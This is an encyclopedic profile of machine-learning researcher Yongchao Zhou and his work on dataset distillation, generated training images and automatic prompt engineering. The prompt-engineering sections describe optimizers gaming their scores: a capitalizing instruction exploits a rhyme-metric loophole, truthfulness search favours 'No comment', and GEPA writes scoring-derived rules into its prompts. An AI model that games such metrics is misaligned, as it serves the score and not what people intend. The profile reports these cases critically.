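# Yongchao Zhou: machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute

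## Career, affiliations and collaborators

Yongchao Zhou is a machine-learning researcher who published from the University of Toronto between 2022 and 2024. Some of the papers also list an affiliation with Google or with the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Zhou contributed to seven projects in those years, five of them as first author. The earliest concerns image datasets. In late 2022 Zhou turned to the instructions that people write for language models, and most of the later papers try to make these models more efficient to run or to find where they fail.

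Searches found no home page, CV, thesis or interview for Zhou, so this account of Zhou's career relies on the author lists, affiliation lines and footnotes in these papers, and on what institutions publish about Zhou's collaborators.

### Basic terms

Zhou worked with Muresanu and other colleagues on *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), a paper about prompts, the text people give a language model to make it do a task. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then follow written instructions. Two prompts that mean much the same to a person can produce quite different results. The paper's method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), uses a language model to propose instructions and keeps the one that scores best.

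Zhou has worked on two techniques with "distillation" in their names. In dataset distillation, the researcher starts with a large set of real examples, such as tens of thousands of labeled photographs, and tries to learn a very small synthetic set that trains a new model nearly as well. The synthetic set may hold a single image per category, and an optimization procedure adjusts the pixels of each image until it becomes good training material. *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba, 2022) introduced Zhou's method for doing this, neural Feature Regression with Pooling (FRePo).

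Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model that performs a task well but is expensive to run. A student language model can learn from more than the teacher's finished sentences. At each step the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the student learns to assign similar probabilities, which gives it much more to learn from than a single correct answer would. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), on which Zhou is third author, develops a version of this technique.

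Dataset distillation produces a handful of synthetic examples, while knowledge distillation produces a smaller network. The terminology varies slightly across Zhou's papers. In the 2022 paper, Zhou and colleagues use "knowledge distillation" for a family of techniques and "model distillation" for the teacher-and-student technique. The 2023 papers use "knowledge distillation" for the teacher-and-student technique alone, which is the common usage.

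### Affiliations, 2022 to 2024

Zhou's first dated affiliation is in the FRePo paper, released as a preprint in June 2022. Its first page lists Zhou only under the Department of Computer Science, University of Toronto. The paper appeared later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main annual machine-learning conferences.

Zhou lists both the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute as affiliations on the prompting paper, published in November 2022. The paper names Zhou, Andrei Ioan Muresanu and Ziwen Han as equal contributors. The added Vector affiliation more likely reflects Zhou's work in a research group with ties to both places than a new job. All seven authors list Vector, including Muresanu, whose university was Waterloo, and the last author, Jimmy Ba, is on Vector's faculty.

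Zhou's first recorded link to Google dates from 2023. The strongest evidence for it is in *DistillSpec* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, October 2023), a paper on using knowledge distillation to speed up text generation. The paper lists Zhou's affiliations as Google Research and the University of Toronto, and a footnote describes both Zhou and the second author, Kaifeng Lyu of Princeton, as "Student Researcher at Google Research." Zhou was therefore still a student when doing the work, but the paper does not specify the degree or the dates of the placement. Zhou was also one of the three corresponding authors and gave a Toronto computer-science address, which fits a temporary placement better than a move to the company.

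The other two Google papers list Zhou's affiliations but no role. The 2023 knowledge distillation paper lists Zhou under Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, which Zhou, Alon and colleagues released in February 2024, gives the same two affiliations and studies whether models that learn to add short numbers can add longer ones. Google Research and Google DeepMind are different parts of the company, so Zhou may have had two placements, or one that covered both. The DeepMind affiliation on these papers does not show that Zhou had a permanent post there.

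Zhou's connection with LG Electronics is weaker still. Ehsan Nezhadarya, the second author of the FRePo paper, worked at LG Electronics Canada's Toronto AI Lab, and the company funded the project. Companies often fund university research and contribute a co-author without hiring the students involved. The paper lists only the university as Zhou's affiliation, so there is no good reason to include an LG internship in Zhou's career.

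The 2024 paper is Zhou's last known one, and no thesis or later employer is on record. The *Yongchao Zhou* profile on Hugging Face, a site where many researchers share models and data, appears to be Zhou's because it shows the same GitHub name that hosts the FRePo code. The profile links to the 2024 paper but lists no biography, organization or public models.

### Jimmy Ba and the question of supervision

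The senior figure in Zhou's Toronto work is Jimmy Ba, who completed a PhD under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Ba is best known for Adam, an algorithm published with Diederik Kingma in 2015 that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training. The Vector Institute describes Adam on its profile page *Jimmy Ba* as one of the standard algorithms for training deep learning models.

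The available sources show only that Zhou was a student at the University of Toronto who worked with Jimmy Ba. Zhou may well have been Ba's doctoral student, but no available source confirms this or names Zhou's degree program. Ba is the last author on the FRePo paper, the prompting paper and a 2023 project on generated training images, and in machine learning the last author is usually the supervisor. CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that funds Ba's chair, lists five selected publications in its profile *Jimmy Ba*, and Zhou is the first author of two of them. Ba's personal publication list includes the FRePo paper, but Ba gives no list of students.

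Ba was one of the twelve founders of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company, and led research and safety efforts there. Ba announced a departure from the company on February 10, 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* for Fortune. It is less clear whether Ba still holds the Toronto post. Undated Vector and CIFAR pages list Ba as an assistant professor on leave, while The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) describes Ba as a former professor. Both descriptions could easily stem from a university appointment on leave. No report of a new post for Ba has surfaced.

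### Who worked with Zhou on what

The *Zhou, Yongchao* page of ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, has ten entries but covers only seven projects, because conferences and their workshops often publish versions of the same work. Three of the entries are for the prompting project, and two are for a paper on the risks of language-model agents. The table lists each project once, with the year in which the work first appeared.

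| Collaborator | Affiliation on the shared papers | Projects shared with Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto, Vector Institute | Dataset distillation (2022); automatic prompting (2022); generated training images (2023); risks of language-model agents (2023) |
| Silviu Pitis | University of Toronto, Vector Institute | Automatic prompting (2022); risks of language-model agents (2023) |
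| Keiran Paster | University of Toronto, Vector Institute | Automatic prompting (2022) |
| Harris Chan | University of Toronto, Vector Institute | Automatic prompting (2022) |
| Rishabh Agarwal | Google DeepMind; also Mila, a Montreal institute, on the two 2023 papers | Knowledge distillation (2023); faster text generation (2023); length generalization (2024) |

(For the agent-risk paper, the affiliations of Ba and Pitis are those they gave on the 2022 prompting paper.)

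Zhou's co-authors fall into two groups, one in Toronto that includes Ba and the other made up of Agarwal and the Google researchers. No one but Zhou has worked with both groups on these papers. The division roughly follows subject matter. With the Toronto group, Zhou worked on synthetic training data and prompts. The work with Agarwal and the Google researchers was closer to engineering, and covered how to make a small model imitate a large one, how to generate text faster, and how far a model's arithmetic extends beyond its training examples.

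Paster and Chan worked with Zhou only on the prompting project, but each had published with Ba before 2022. Pitis, who had also worked with Ba before then, is the only member of the group besides Ba who worked with Zhou on a second project.

Zhou is first author on the dataset distillation, prompting, generated-image, text-generation and length papers, third of seven on the knowledge distillation paper, and fifth of nine on the agent-risk paper. Author order is a rough guide to who did the work, but it is reason enough not to call the last two papers Zhou's own, as one could with FRePo.

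### A namesake in the bibliographies

The *Yongchao Zhou* page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, mixes Zhou's papers with those of another scientist. As of its April 25, 2024 update, the page included two articles from the journal Remote Sensing: one from 2022 on aerosols in Central Asia, and one from 2023 on dust weather between 1989 and 2021 in the Tarim Basin, a desert region in northwestern China.

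These two articles are almost certainly by someone else. Xin Gao and Jiaqiang Lei co-authored both of them but none of the machine-learning papers, and their subject is unrelated to Zhou's work. The articles are also missing from ML Anthology, but this is weaker evidence because that index covers machine-learning venues and would omit them whoever wrote them.

The dblp page also omits the knowledge distillation paper with Agarwal, which ML Anthology includes. What looks like one project with Hshmat Sahak and Ba on generated training images appears as *Training on Thin Air* in dblp and as *Using Synthetic Data for Data Augmentation to Improve Classification Accuracy* in ML Anthology. If these are separate works, Zhou's total would rise from seven to eight.

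Ba's own publication list includes a 2019 paper on automatic robot design with a co-author given as "Zhou, Y." Neither index attributes that paper to Yongchao Zhou, and a common surname and one initial are not enough to identify the co-author. The paper therefore does not establish that Zhou's collaboration with Ba began three years before FRePo.

### Statements on AI risk and governance

General searches found no interviews with or essays by Zhou, and no personal statement on AI risk or governance, though a talk or social-media post could still exist.

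Some of the joint papers touch on safety. The agent-risk paper is directly about it, and the prompting paper includes experiments on steering a language model toward truthful answers. But the agent-risk paper has nine authors and the prompting paper has seven, and a researcher can join such a project because of concern about the risks, interest in the technical problem, or a colleague's request for help. Zhou's reasons are not public, so readers cannot infer from the papers how dangerous Zhou thinks language models are or what Zhou thinks governments should do about them.

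## Dataset distillation and generated training images

Zhou's two image papers create artificial training data. FRePo compresses a large dataset into a handful of synthetic images, while the 2023 paper uses an image generator to enlarge a dataset.

### Two nested problems

Dataset distillation places one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which a network with random starting parameters learns from the synthetic images. The outer problem is to choose those images so that the trained network makes as few errors as possible on real data. Zhou and colleagues write this as:

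S* = argmin F(S), where F(S) = E[ L( Alg(θ, S), T ) ]

S is the synthetic dataset, T is the real one, and θ is the network's starting parameters. Alg(θ, S) is the network that results from training on S, and L measures its error on T. E is the average over many random values of θ, because images that suit only one network would be of little use. S* is the synthetic dataset that gives the lowest average error.

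Improving a synthetic image in the outer problem requires a gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the final error. A changed pixel alters the first update to the network, which alters the second, and so on through the whole of training. The direct way to compute the gradient is to store every training step and work backward through all of them. Memory use therefore grows with the length of training, and over long runs the gradient can explode or shrink to almost nothing.

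Working backward through only the last few steps takes less computation, but it leaves out the pixels' influence on earlier steps and can badly bias the gradient. Other methods optimize for an easier goal instead. MTT, FRePo's main rival in 2022, adjusts the images until training on them moves a network's parameters along roughly the same path as training on real data. Images that reproduce the path well do not necessarily give the best final accuracy.

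### How FRePo works

FRePo shrinks the inner problem until it has an exact solution. Most of an image classifier is a feature extractor, a stack of layers that turns an image into a long list of numbers. The last layer combines those numbers into a score for each category. If the extractor stays fixed and the error is a squared error, a formula gives the best last layer directly, with no training steps to store. Each round goes as follows:

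1. Pick one network at random from a pool of ten, and draw a batch of 1,024 real images.
2. Freeze the network's feature extractor and compute features for the real batch and for all the synthetic images.
3. Fit the best last layer to the synthetic images by kernel ridge regression, and use it to predict the labels of the real batch.
4. Work backward from the prediction error, through the formula and the frozen extractor, and adjust the synthetic images and their labels.
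5. Unfreeze the network and train all of it on the updated synthetic images for one step. After about 100 such steps, replace it with a new random network.

The error in step 3 is:

L = ½ ‖ Yₜ − Kₜₛ (Kₛₛ + λI)⁻¹ Yₛ ‖²

Yₜ holds the labels of the real batch and Yₛ those of the synthetic images. Kₜₛ is a table of similarities between each real image and each synthetic one. The method computes each similarity by multiplying the two images' features entry by entry and adding up the results. Kₛₛ is the same kind of table, but compares the synthetic images with each other. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the solution stable when some synthetic images are nearly alike. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared errors.

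The prediction for a real image is a weighted sum of its similarities to the synthetic images. With one synthetic image for each of 100 categories, the matrix to invert is only 100 by 100, so inverting it takes a computer almost no time.

The shortcut assumes that images good for training the last layer are also good for training the whole network. The evidence for this is experimental. Zhou and colleagues compared FRePo with a version that works backward through a single training step. That version's images gave worse test accuracy the longer the optimization ran, a problem FRePo largely avoided. The assumption still holds only imperfectly. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, ridge regression on the learned features reached 19.1% accuracy with one synthetic image per category, while an ordinary network trained on the same images reached 15.4%.

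The pool of networks helps prevent the images from working with only one network or at only one stage of its training. Using several networks gave better results than using one.

### Accuracy, speed and limits

To test a distilled set, Zhou and colleagues trained networks on it from scratch and measured their accuracy on held-out real images. The table lists FRePo's three largest gains over earlier methods with one image per category, followed by three settings where a competing method was more accurate.

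| Dataset | Synthetic images per category | Best rival | FRePo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 (small photographs, 100 categories) | 1 | 24.3% (MTT) | 28.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 8.8% (MTT) | 15.4% |
| CUB-200 (200 kinds of bird) | 1 | 2.2% (MTT) | 12.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 1 | 49.9% (KIP) | 46.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 categories) | 10 | 87.2% (MTT) | 86.2% |
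| CIFAR100 | 50 | 47.7% (MTT) | 44.3% |

KIP also uses kernel ridge regression, but with a kernel that describes infinitely wide networks, and it can take thousands of GPU hours. FRePo did best with many categories and very few images for each.

ImageNet-1K, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, was the hardest test. At a reduced resolution, training on one synthetic image per category gave 7.5% accuracy, compared with 1.1% for one random real photograph per category. Training the same network on the full dataset, with the same type of error, gave 19.8%.

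Much of this gain depends on FRePo adjusting the labels along with the images, so that the labels can reflect which categories resemble each other. On CIFAR100, the learned label for "girl" also has high values for "woman," "boy" and "baby." With fixed labels, accuracy on ImageNet-1K fell to 1.6%, barely better than training on random photographs. Adjusting the labels mattered less on the smaller datasets, where FRePo with fixed labels reached 25.4% on CIFAR100 and 12.4% on Tiny ImageNet, ahead of MTT on both.

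FRePo was also much faster. With one image per category on CIFAR100, it reached 23.4% in 38 seconds, while MTT needed 3,805 seconds to reach 24.0%. Both ran on the same type of GPU but in different software frameworks, which may account for a little of the hundredfold difference. FRePo needs more computation as the synthetic set grows, because it uses every synthetic image in every round and the computation for the matrix inversion grows with the cube of the number of images. One round took about 11 milliseconds with 100 images and 123 milliseconds with 6,400. Zhou and colleagues expected tens of thousands of images to be difficult.

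The main caveat to FRePo's accuracy gains is that they come from a wider network as well as the method. Ridge regression works poorly unless each image has many more features than there are synthetic images, so FRePo used a wider network than most of its rivals. On the narrower network that MTT used, with the same kind of normalization, FRePo's CIFAR100 score dropped to 24.8% with one image per category, about level with MTT, and to 31.2% with ten, well below MTT's 40.1%. The comparison in the table is still reasonable, since Zhou and colleagues also tried the rival methods on the wider network and reported whichever result was better.

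FRePo's images transferred well to other kinds of network. With ten images per category on CIFAR10, the older AlexNet design reached 61.9% accuracy when trained on FRePo's images, compared with 57.2% on KIP's and 34.2% on MTT's.

### Continual learning and privacy

Zhou and colleagues tried two uses for distilled data. One was continual learning, in which a model learns new categories in stages and tends to forget the earlier ones, so researchers keep a small memory of past examples. When that memory held 20 distilled images per CIFAR100 category, final accuracy was 41.6% after five stages, against 33.9% for the next-best method. In a ten-stage test, the figures were 38.0% and 34.0%. The 2,000 images from the five-stage test worked only about as well as 1,000 images distilled from the whole dataset at once, probably because separate rounds produce redundant images.

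The other use was protecting privacy. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a model was trained on a particular example. Zhou and colleagues distilled 10,000 handwritten digits into 500 images and ran five standard attacks, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect detection. The attacks scored between 0.97 and 1.00 against models trained on the real digits, but only between 0.51 and 0.53 against models trained on FRePo's images. Training on the distilled images reduced accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.5%.

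The attacks scored almost as low, at 0.50 to 0.55, against a model trained on 500 random real digits, so much of the protection may come from the small number of examples. Distillation more clearly improved accuracy, which was 96.8% with the random digits. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) reports more successful membership attacks on distilled versions of Tiny ImageNet. Against MTT's images for a small convolutional network, the attack score was 0.64 with ten images per category and 0.81 with 50, the same number per category as in Zhou's test. These figures do not refute the FRePo result, but they are a good reason not to assume it holds for datasets harder than simple pictures of digits and clothing.

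### Where FRePo stands in 2026

FRePo no longer holds the accuracy records. With one image per category, *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss* (2026) reports 42.7% on CIFAR100, 31.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 14.5% on ImageNet-1K, roughly one and a half to two times FRePo's scores. With 50 images per category on CIFAR100, *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching* (2026) reports 57.4%, compared with FRePo's 44.3%. Researchers still use FRePo for comparison, as in the transfer-learning tests of *Dataset Distillation Based on Saliency-Driven Prototype Alignment* (2026).

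Differentiating through training, the compute-heavy approach that FRePo avoided, has also improved. *Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation* (Feng, Vedantam and Kempe, 2023) differentiated through a randomly placed window of training steps and set new records on several standard datasets. *Beyond Random* (2025) continues that line of work.

Comparisons between papers are rough because networks and training recipes differ. Bo, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Distillation via Spectral Filtering*, show mathematically that FRePo emphasizes fine textures over broad shapes and colors. With ten images per category, their method, which covers both, reached 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR100, compared with 42.5% for FRePo, but only 52.1% on CIFAR10, compared with 65.5% for FRePo. They took FRePo's figures from the 2022 paper, while the networks in their tests also learned from a teacher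 network.

Many recent methods give each synthetic image "soft" labels, probabilities for every category from a teacher model trained on the full dataset. This extra help has led some researchers to question the progress of the whole field. The DD-Ranking Team (2025), in *DD-Ranking*, found that random real images with soft labels usually did better than distilled ones. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, tested five large-scale methods on ImageNet-1K without soft labels. Only RDED, which builds its images from patches of real ones, reliably beat random real images. Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, compared seven recent methods with careful selection of real images. On large datasets, the best distilled sets only matched the selected images or did worse, and they took far more resources to make.

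None of these three papers tested FRePo. Its ImageNet-1K result looks open to the same criticism because it fell so far with fixed labels, though FRePo learns its labels without a teacher. FRePo's results on small datasets are probably sounder. Dey and colleagues found that trajectory matching, the approach behind MTT, beat both random and well-chosen real images on Tiny ImageNet without soft labels. FRePo had outscored MTT on that dataset in 2022.

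### Training on generated images

Real images were also hard to beat in Zhou's next image project. In *Training on Thin Air* (2023), Zhou, Sahak and Ba asked whether Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image generator, could produce better training data than the original photographs. Their workshop paper *Using Synthetic Data for Data Augmentation to Improve Classification Accuracy* (2023) describes the same method in nearly the same words, so the two papers almost certainly belong to one project and count once in Zhou's total of seven.

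The method, Diffusion Inversion, uses no written prompts. Stable Diffusion normally turns a prompt into numerical vectors that guide it as it removes noise from a random starting image. Zhou and colleagues kept the model fixed and, for each real photograph, searched for the vector that best guided it to reproduce that photograph. They then generated variants by adding noise to the vector or blending it with another photograph's vector. Because every photograph has its own vector, the generated images cover the whole original dataset, which is hard to ensure with prompts.

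A classifier trained only on generated images, with 45 variants per photograph, reached 89.0% accuracy on STL10, a set of everyday objects and animals, compared with 83.3% for one trained on the real photographs. On ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet categories, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 95.4%. The generated set had to be roughly three times the size of the real one to produce higher accuracy.

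MixUp, a much simpler technique that blends pairs of training images, did almost as well on STL10, raising accuracy on the real photographs to 89.4%. The two approaches work better together, and generated images with a related blending technique reached 92.6%.

The method produced lower accuracy than real data on the full CIFAR sets, with 94.6% versus 95.1% on CIFAR10 and 74.4% versus 77.9% on CIFAR100. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the generator's image compression, which discards detail that matters in such small images. They found that compression alone lowered the accuracy obtained with real CIFAR100 images by several percentage points.

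Retrieving existing photographs was another strong alternative to generating images. Zhou and colleagues searched LAION, the huge collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, for the closest matches to each photograph in STL10, which covers common subjects such as cars and dogs. Fifty matches per photograph gave 90.9%, compared with 88.7% for 45 generated variants. The abstract's claim that the method consistently outperforms retrieval is therefore too strong.

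Retrieval failed on specialized images that are rare on the web. On a set of blood-cell images it never exceeded 28%, while Diffusion Inversion reached 93.7%. The original medical images were still better training data than the generated ones, so the method's most plausible use in such fields is to supplement a small collection of real images.

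## Automatic prompt engineering

With FRePo, Zhou looked for images that would train a network well. APE, the method in the November 2022 prompting paper, searches for a better prompt and leaves the language model unchanged. Gradients help little in this search, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts and OpenAI did not give outside users access to the internals of the models tested. APE therefore works by trial and error.

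### Searching for an instruction

The idea comes from program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. Zhou and colleagues treat the instruction as the program and the language model as the computer that runs it. The user supplies example questions with correct answers, and APE looks for the instruction that best leads the model from one to the other:

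ρ* = argmax E[ f(ρ, Q, A) ]

ρ is an instruction, Q is a question and A is its correct answer. f is a score for how well the model handles Q when its prompt contains ρ, and E is the average over all the question-answer pairs. "Argmax" means the instruction with the highest average, which is ρ*.

The simplest score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues also tried the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, but the simple score was a better guide to performance on new questions, so they made it the default. The search goes as follows:

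1. Show a language model a few of the examples and ask what instruction could have produced them. Repeat this to collect a pool of candidates, 50 by default.
2. Score each candidate on a small random subset of the examples.
3. Drop the weak candidates and score the others on more examples.
4. Optionally, ask the language model to reword the surviving instructions without changing their meaning, and score the new versions too.
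5. Keep the instruction with the highest score on all the training examples.

The prompt in step 1 describes a fictional scenario in which someone gave a friend an instruction and some inputs, and the friend wrote an output for each. It lists the inputs and outputs, and the model has to fill in the instruction.

For example, a user might have 40 dates written like "3 May 2021" and want each in the form "2021-05-03." The language model would propose three instructions, and APE would first test them on ten dates.

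| Candidate instruction (invented) | Correct on first 10 dates | Correct on all 40 dates |
|---|---|---|
| "Write the date in numbers." | 4 | 15 |
| "Write the year, month and day in numbers, with hyphens between them." | 9 | 37 |
| "Write down the year." | 0 | Not scored |

APE drops the third candidate after ten dates, which saves 30 calls to the model, and chooses the second, which got 37 of 40 correct. If step 4 produced a clearer version of that instruction, the new version would have to get at least 38 right to replace it. The user doesn't have to describe the format, because the examples show it.

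### Tests on InstructGPT

Most of the tests used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The main benchmark has 24 short tasks, such as making a word plural, naming the larger of two animals or translating a word into German. Each comes with an instruction written by a human annotator. With no worked examples in the prompt, APE's instructions did about as well as or better than the human ones on all 24 tasks. Their interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, was 0.810, compared with 0.749 for the human instructions.

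The preprint's abstract still gives an earlier count of 19 of 24, and the conference abstract gives 21. The final count came after Zhou and colleagues found better settings for APE and reran five tasks. Accuracy on one of these, picking the animals out of a list, rose from 12.6% to 61.2%. Three of the five new scores were still below the human ones, by at most one percentage point. Rerunning only some of the tasks also favors APE slightly, since the new settings might have lowered its scores on the others.

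One of the 24 successes depends on a loophole in the scoring, which counted every word as a rhyme for itself. For the rhyming task, APE chose an instruction to capitalize the first letter of the input, and it scored 100%. An instruction to find a rhyme scored 55%. When Zhou and colleagues added examples of real rhymes to the prompt, the capitalizing instruction's score fell to 3%. They reported the problem and found that scoring candidates with examples in the prompt reduced it.

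They also tested APE on 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. APE's instructions beat the human prompts on 13 tasks, tied on four and lost on four. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, the object-counting score rose from 2 with the human prompt to 44 with APE's. But the human prompts were often easy to beat, since ten of the 21 scored 3 or less. APE did worst at spotting a humorous change to a film or band name, where it scored −14.7 and the human prompt scored 1.3.

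### "Let's work this out in a step by step way"

APE's best-known product is the prompt "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure ..." Earlier in 2022, Kojima and colleagues had found that InstructGPT did much better at arithmetic if its answer began with "Let's think step by step." Zhou and colleagues used that sentence to collect worked solutions, discarded those with wrong answers, and had APE search for an opening, starting with "Let's," that made the correct solutions most probable.

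| Test | No such sentence | "Let's think step by step" | APE's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 17.7% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% | 43.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement over asking the question alone came from asking the model to reason in steps, a technique discovered by people. APE's rewording of that request added 3.3 points on MultiArith and 2.3 on GSM8K. It improved results on six of the 12 reasoning tasks in the earlier study.

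### Size of the search

Drawing more candidate instructions helped, with diminishing returns. On a sample of six tasks, the best instruction reached human level once the pool had 64 candidates. Larger models proposed better instructions on average, but small ones also produced some good ones if APE drew enough. The small models were more expensive to use because they wrote long-winded instructions, and most of the cost came from having InstructGPT read every candidate repeatedly during scoring.

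The optional rewording in step 4 added little. Quality leveled off after about three rounds. In a six-task comparison, rewording helped slightly where APE had done worse than the human instructions and made almost no difference elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues left the step out by default because a good first pool usually contained an instruction that was hard to improve by rewording.

### Truthful answers and the claim of control

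Zhou and colleagues also tried to steer InstructGPT toward truthful answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. They used 100 of the questions to choose among 200 candidate instructions and the other 717 for testing. Two language models trained as graders scored each answer for truthfulness and informativeness.

APE's best instructions produced answers that were both true and informative over 40% of the time, compared with about 30% for a human-written prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is weak because the human-written prompt was "not carefully chosen." They also warn that their scores are not comparable with the benchmark's usual results, because they used some of its questions to choose the instructions.

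A larger problem is that "No comment" counts as a true answer. When APE searched for truthfulness alone, it favored instructions that allowed or told the model to decline questions. With the top ten instructions, the model's answers were true 88% to 95% of the time but informative only 22% to 35%. Only 17% to 23% were both, which is worse than with the human prompt. Searching for both qualities made this problem less severe, but the share of true answers fell to between 61% and 72%.

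Zhou and co-authors nevertheless write in the paper's conclusion that their work "builds the foundation to control and steer generative artificial intelligence." *Steering Large Language Models Using APE* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022), a shorter version for a machine-learning safety workshop, calls the trial and error of prompt writing an "alignment process" and offers APE as a way to save people some of that effort.

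"Alignment" usually refers more broadly to getting an AI system to do what people intend. APE only raises whatever score the user gives it, and the rhyming and TruthfulQA results are small examples of how much a score can differ from what people intend. A prompt also leaves the model unchanged, so its influence ends once someone removes it. APE is useful for steering a model when the score reflects what people intend, but "foundation" is too strong a word for it.

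### What replaced APE

APE's main weakness as a search method is that it makes little use of information from failed instructions. It discards weak instructions without analyzing why they failed, and its rewording step is meant to preserve the old instruction's meaning, including any mistakes. Most later methods give the language model more information before it proposes another instruction.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, introduced OPRO, a method that prompts a model with its earlier instructions and their scores to generate a better one. On GSM8K with Google's PaLM 2-L, OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 58.8% for APE's 2022 sentence. APE's sentence was chosen for InstructGPT, so this is not a fair test of the search method,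 but it is good evidence that the sentence was never a generally better prompt.

Other methods add written criticism. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) traces a line of work from APE to APO, which has a language model explain the wrong answers and edit the prompt accordingly. PE2 then adds a history of earlier prompts and criticisms. The criticisms are often called "textual gradients," by analogy with neural-network training, but *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the analogy.

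These additions do not always make much difference. *GREATERPROMPT* (2025) compares the methods on GSM8K, with Mistral-7B, a small open model, answering the questions and GPT-4 Turbo writing the prompts. Plain step-by-step prompting scored 48.1%, APE 49.7%, PE2 50.5% and APO 51.0%. With 1,319 test questions, the gap between APE and APO could easily be due to chance.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name that is now one of the main ones researchers test against. GEPA runs a prompt on a few tasks and gives a language model the full record of what happened, including the reasoning and any error messages. The model identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set. It also keeps prompts that are best on at least some tasks, even if their average is lower, because they may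 contain a lesson that the prompt with the best average lacks.

A GEPA prompt can be a page of advice about the task, while APE's prompts were usually a sentence long. Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on two models and report a combined gain of 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, the leading earlier method. On the smaller model, GEPA also beat a standard form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, by 6% on average, using as little as one thirty-fifth of the trial runs.

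APE is still used as a baseline and a starting point. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) ran it on the original 24 tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. (This Zhou is Junjie Zhou of Tsinghua University, not Yongchao Zhou.) APE's instructions averaged 60.0% accuracy, and a slower search that changed them word by word raised this to 63.2%. The biggest gains came where APE's instructions had misdescribed the task. On some other tasks, the refinement lowered accuracy because it fitted the few training examples too closely.

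### Results on current models

APE's step-by-step sentence has lost most of its value because many newer models reason through a problem before they answer. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each. Adding "Think step by step" raised the average scores of two of the three reasoning models by about 3% and lowered the third's by 3.3%, while responses took 20% to 80% longer. Newer reasoning models probably need the instruction even less.

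It is less clear whether searching for prompts still helps in general, and the results depend heavily on the task. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tried four kinds of prompt search, including GEPA, on GPT-6 and Qwen3.8-flash, and found no gain beyond noise in most comparisons. They argue that a better prompt can fix a misunderstanding about format or procedure, but cannot supply knowledge the model lacks or make room for an answer too long for its output limit. The distinction is sensible, but many of their tests used only 20 or 30 questions and would have missed small gains.

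Results on chess puzzles are more varied. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on eight mostly inexpensive models, using 559 puzzles. Four models improved significantly with at least one method. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%, while no method raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna. COPRO, the method closest to APE, had the smallest effect of the six. It proposes instructions, scores them and refines the best ones without looking at the errors. All the searches began from a one-sentence prompt, so a careful human prompt might have achieved some of the same gains.

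Other recent results are more favorable. In *FLARE* (2026), GEPA raised GPT-5-Chat's score at labeling emotions in text from 34.2 to 44.9, and the paper's own method reached 48.7. Prompts may help most on tasks like this, since the boundaries between emotion labels are partly a convention that the model has to be told. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 competition math problems. Convention is a less likely explanation for that gain. The average response time also fell by 30%, and failed calls counted as wrong answers, so some of the gain may come from the model finishing more often. The result comes from a single search, and another run might find a worse prompt.

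Later methods can also exploit the scoring, as APE did with rhymes. Yang and Li found only one large gain, on a financial analysis task, where GEPA raised GPT-6's score from 0.70 to 0.84. The new prompt included rules that GEPA had derived from the scoring feedback. Removing them lowered the score by 0.035, about a quarter of the gain. The rest came from better instructions for the task itself.

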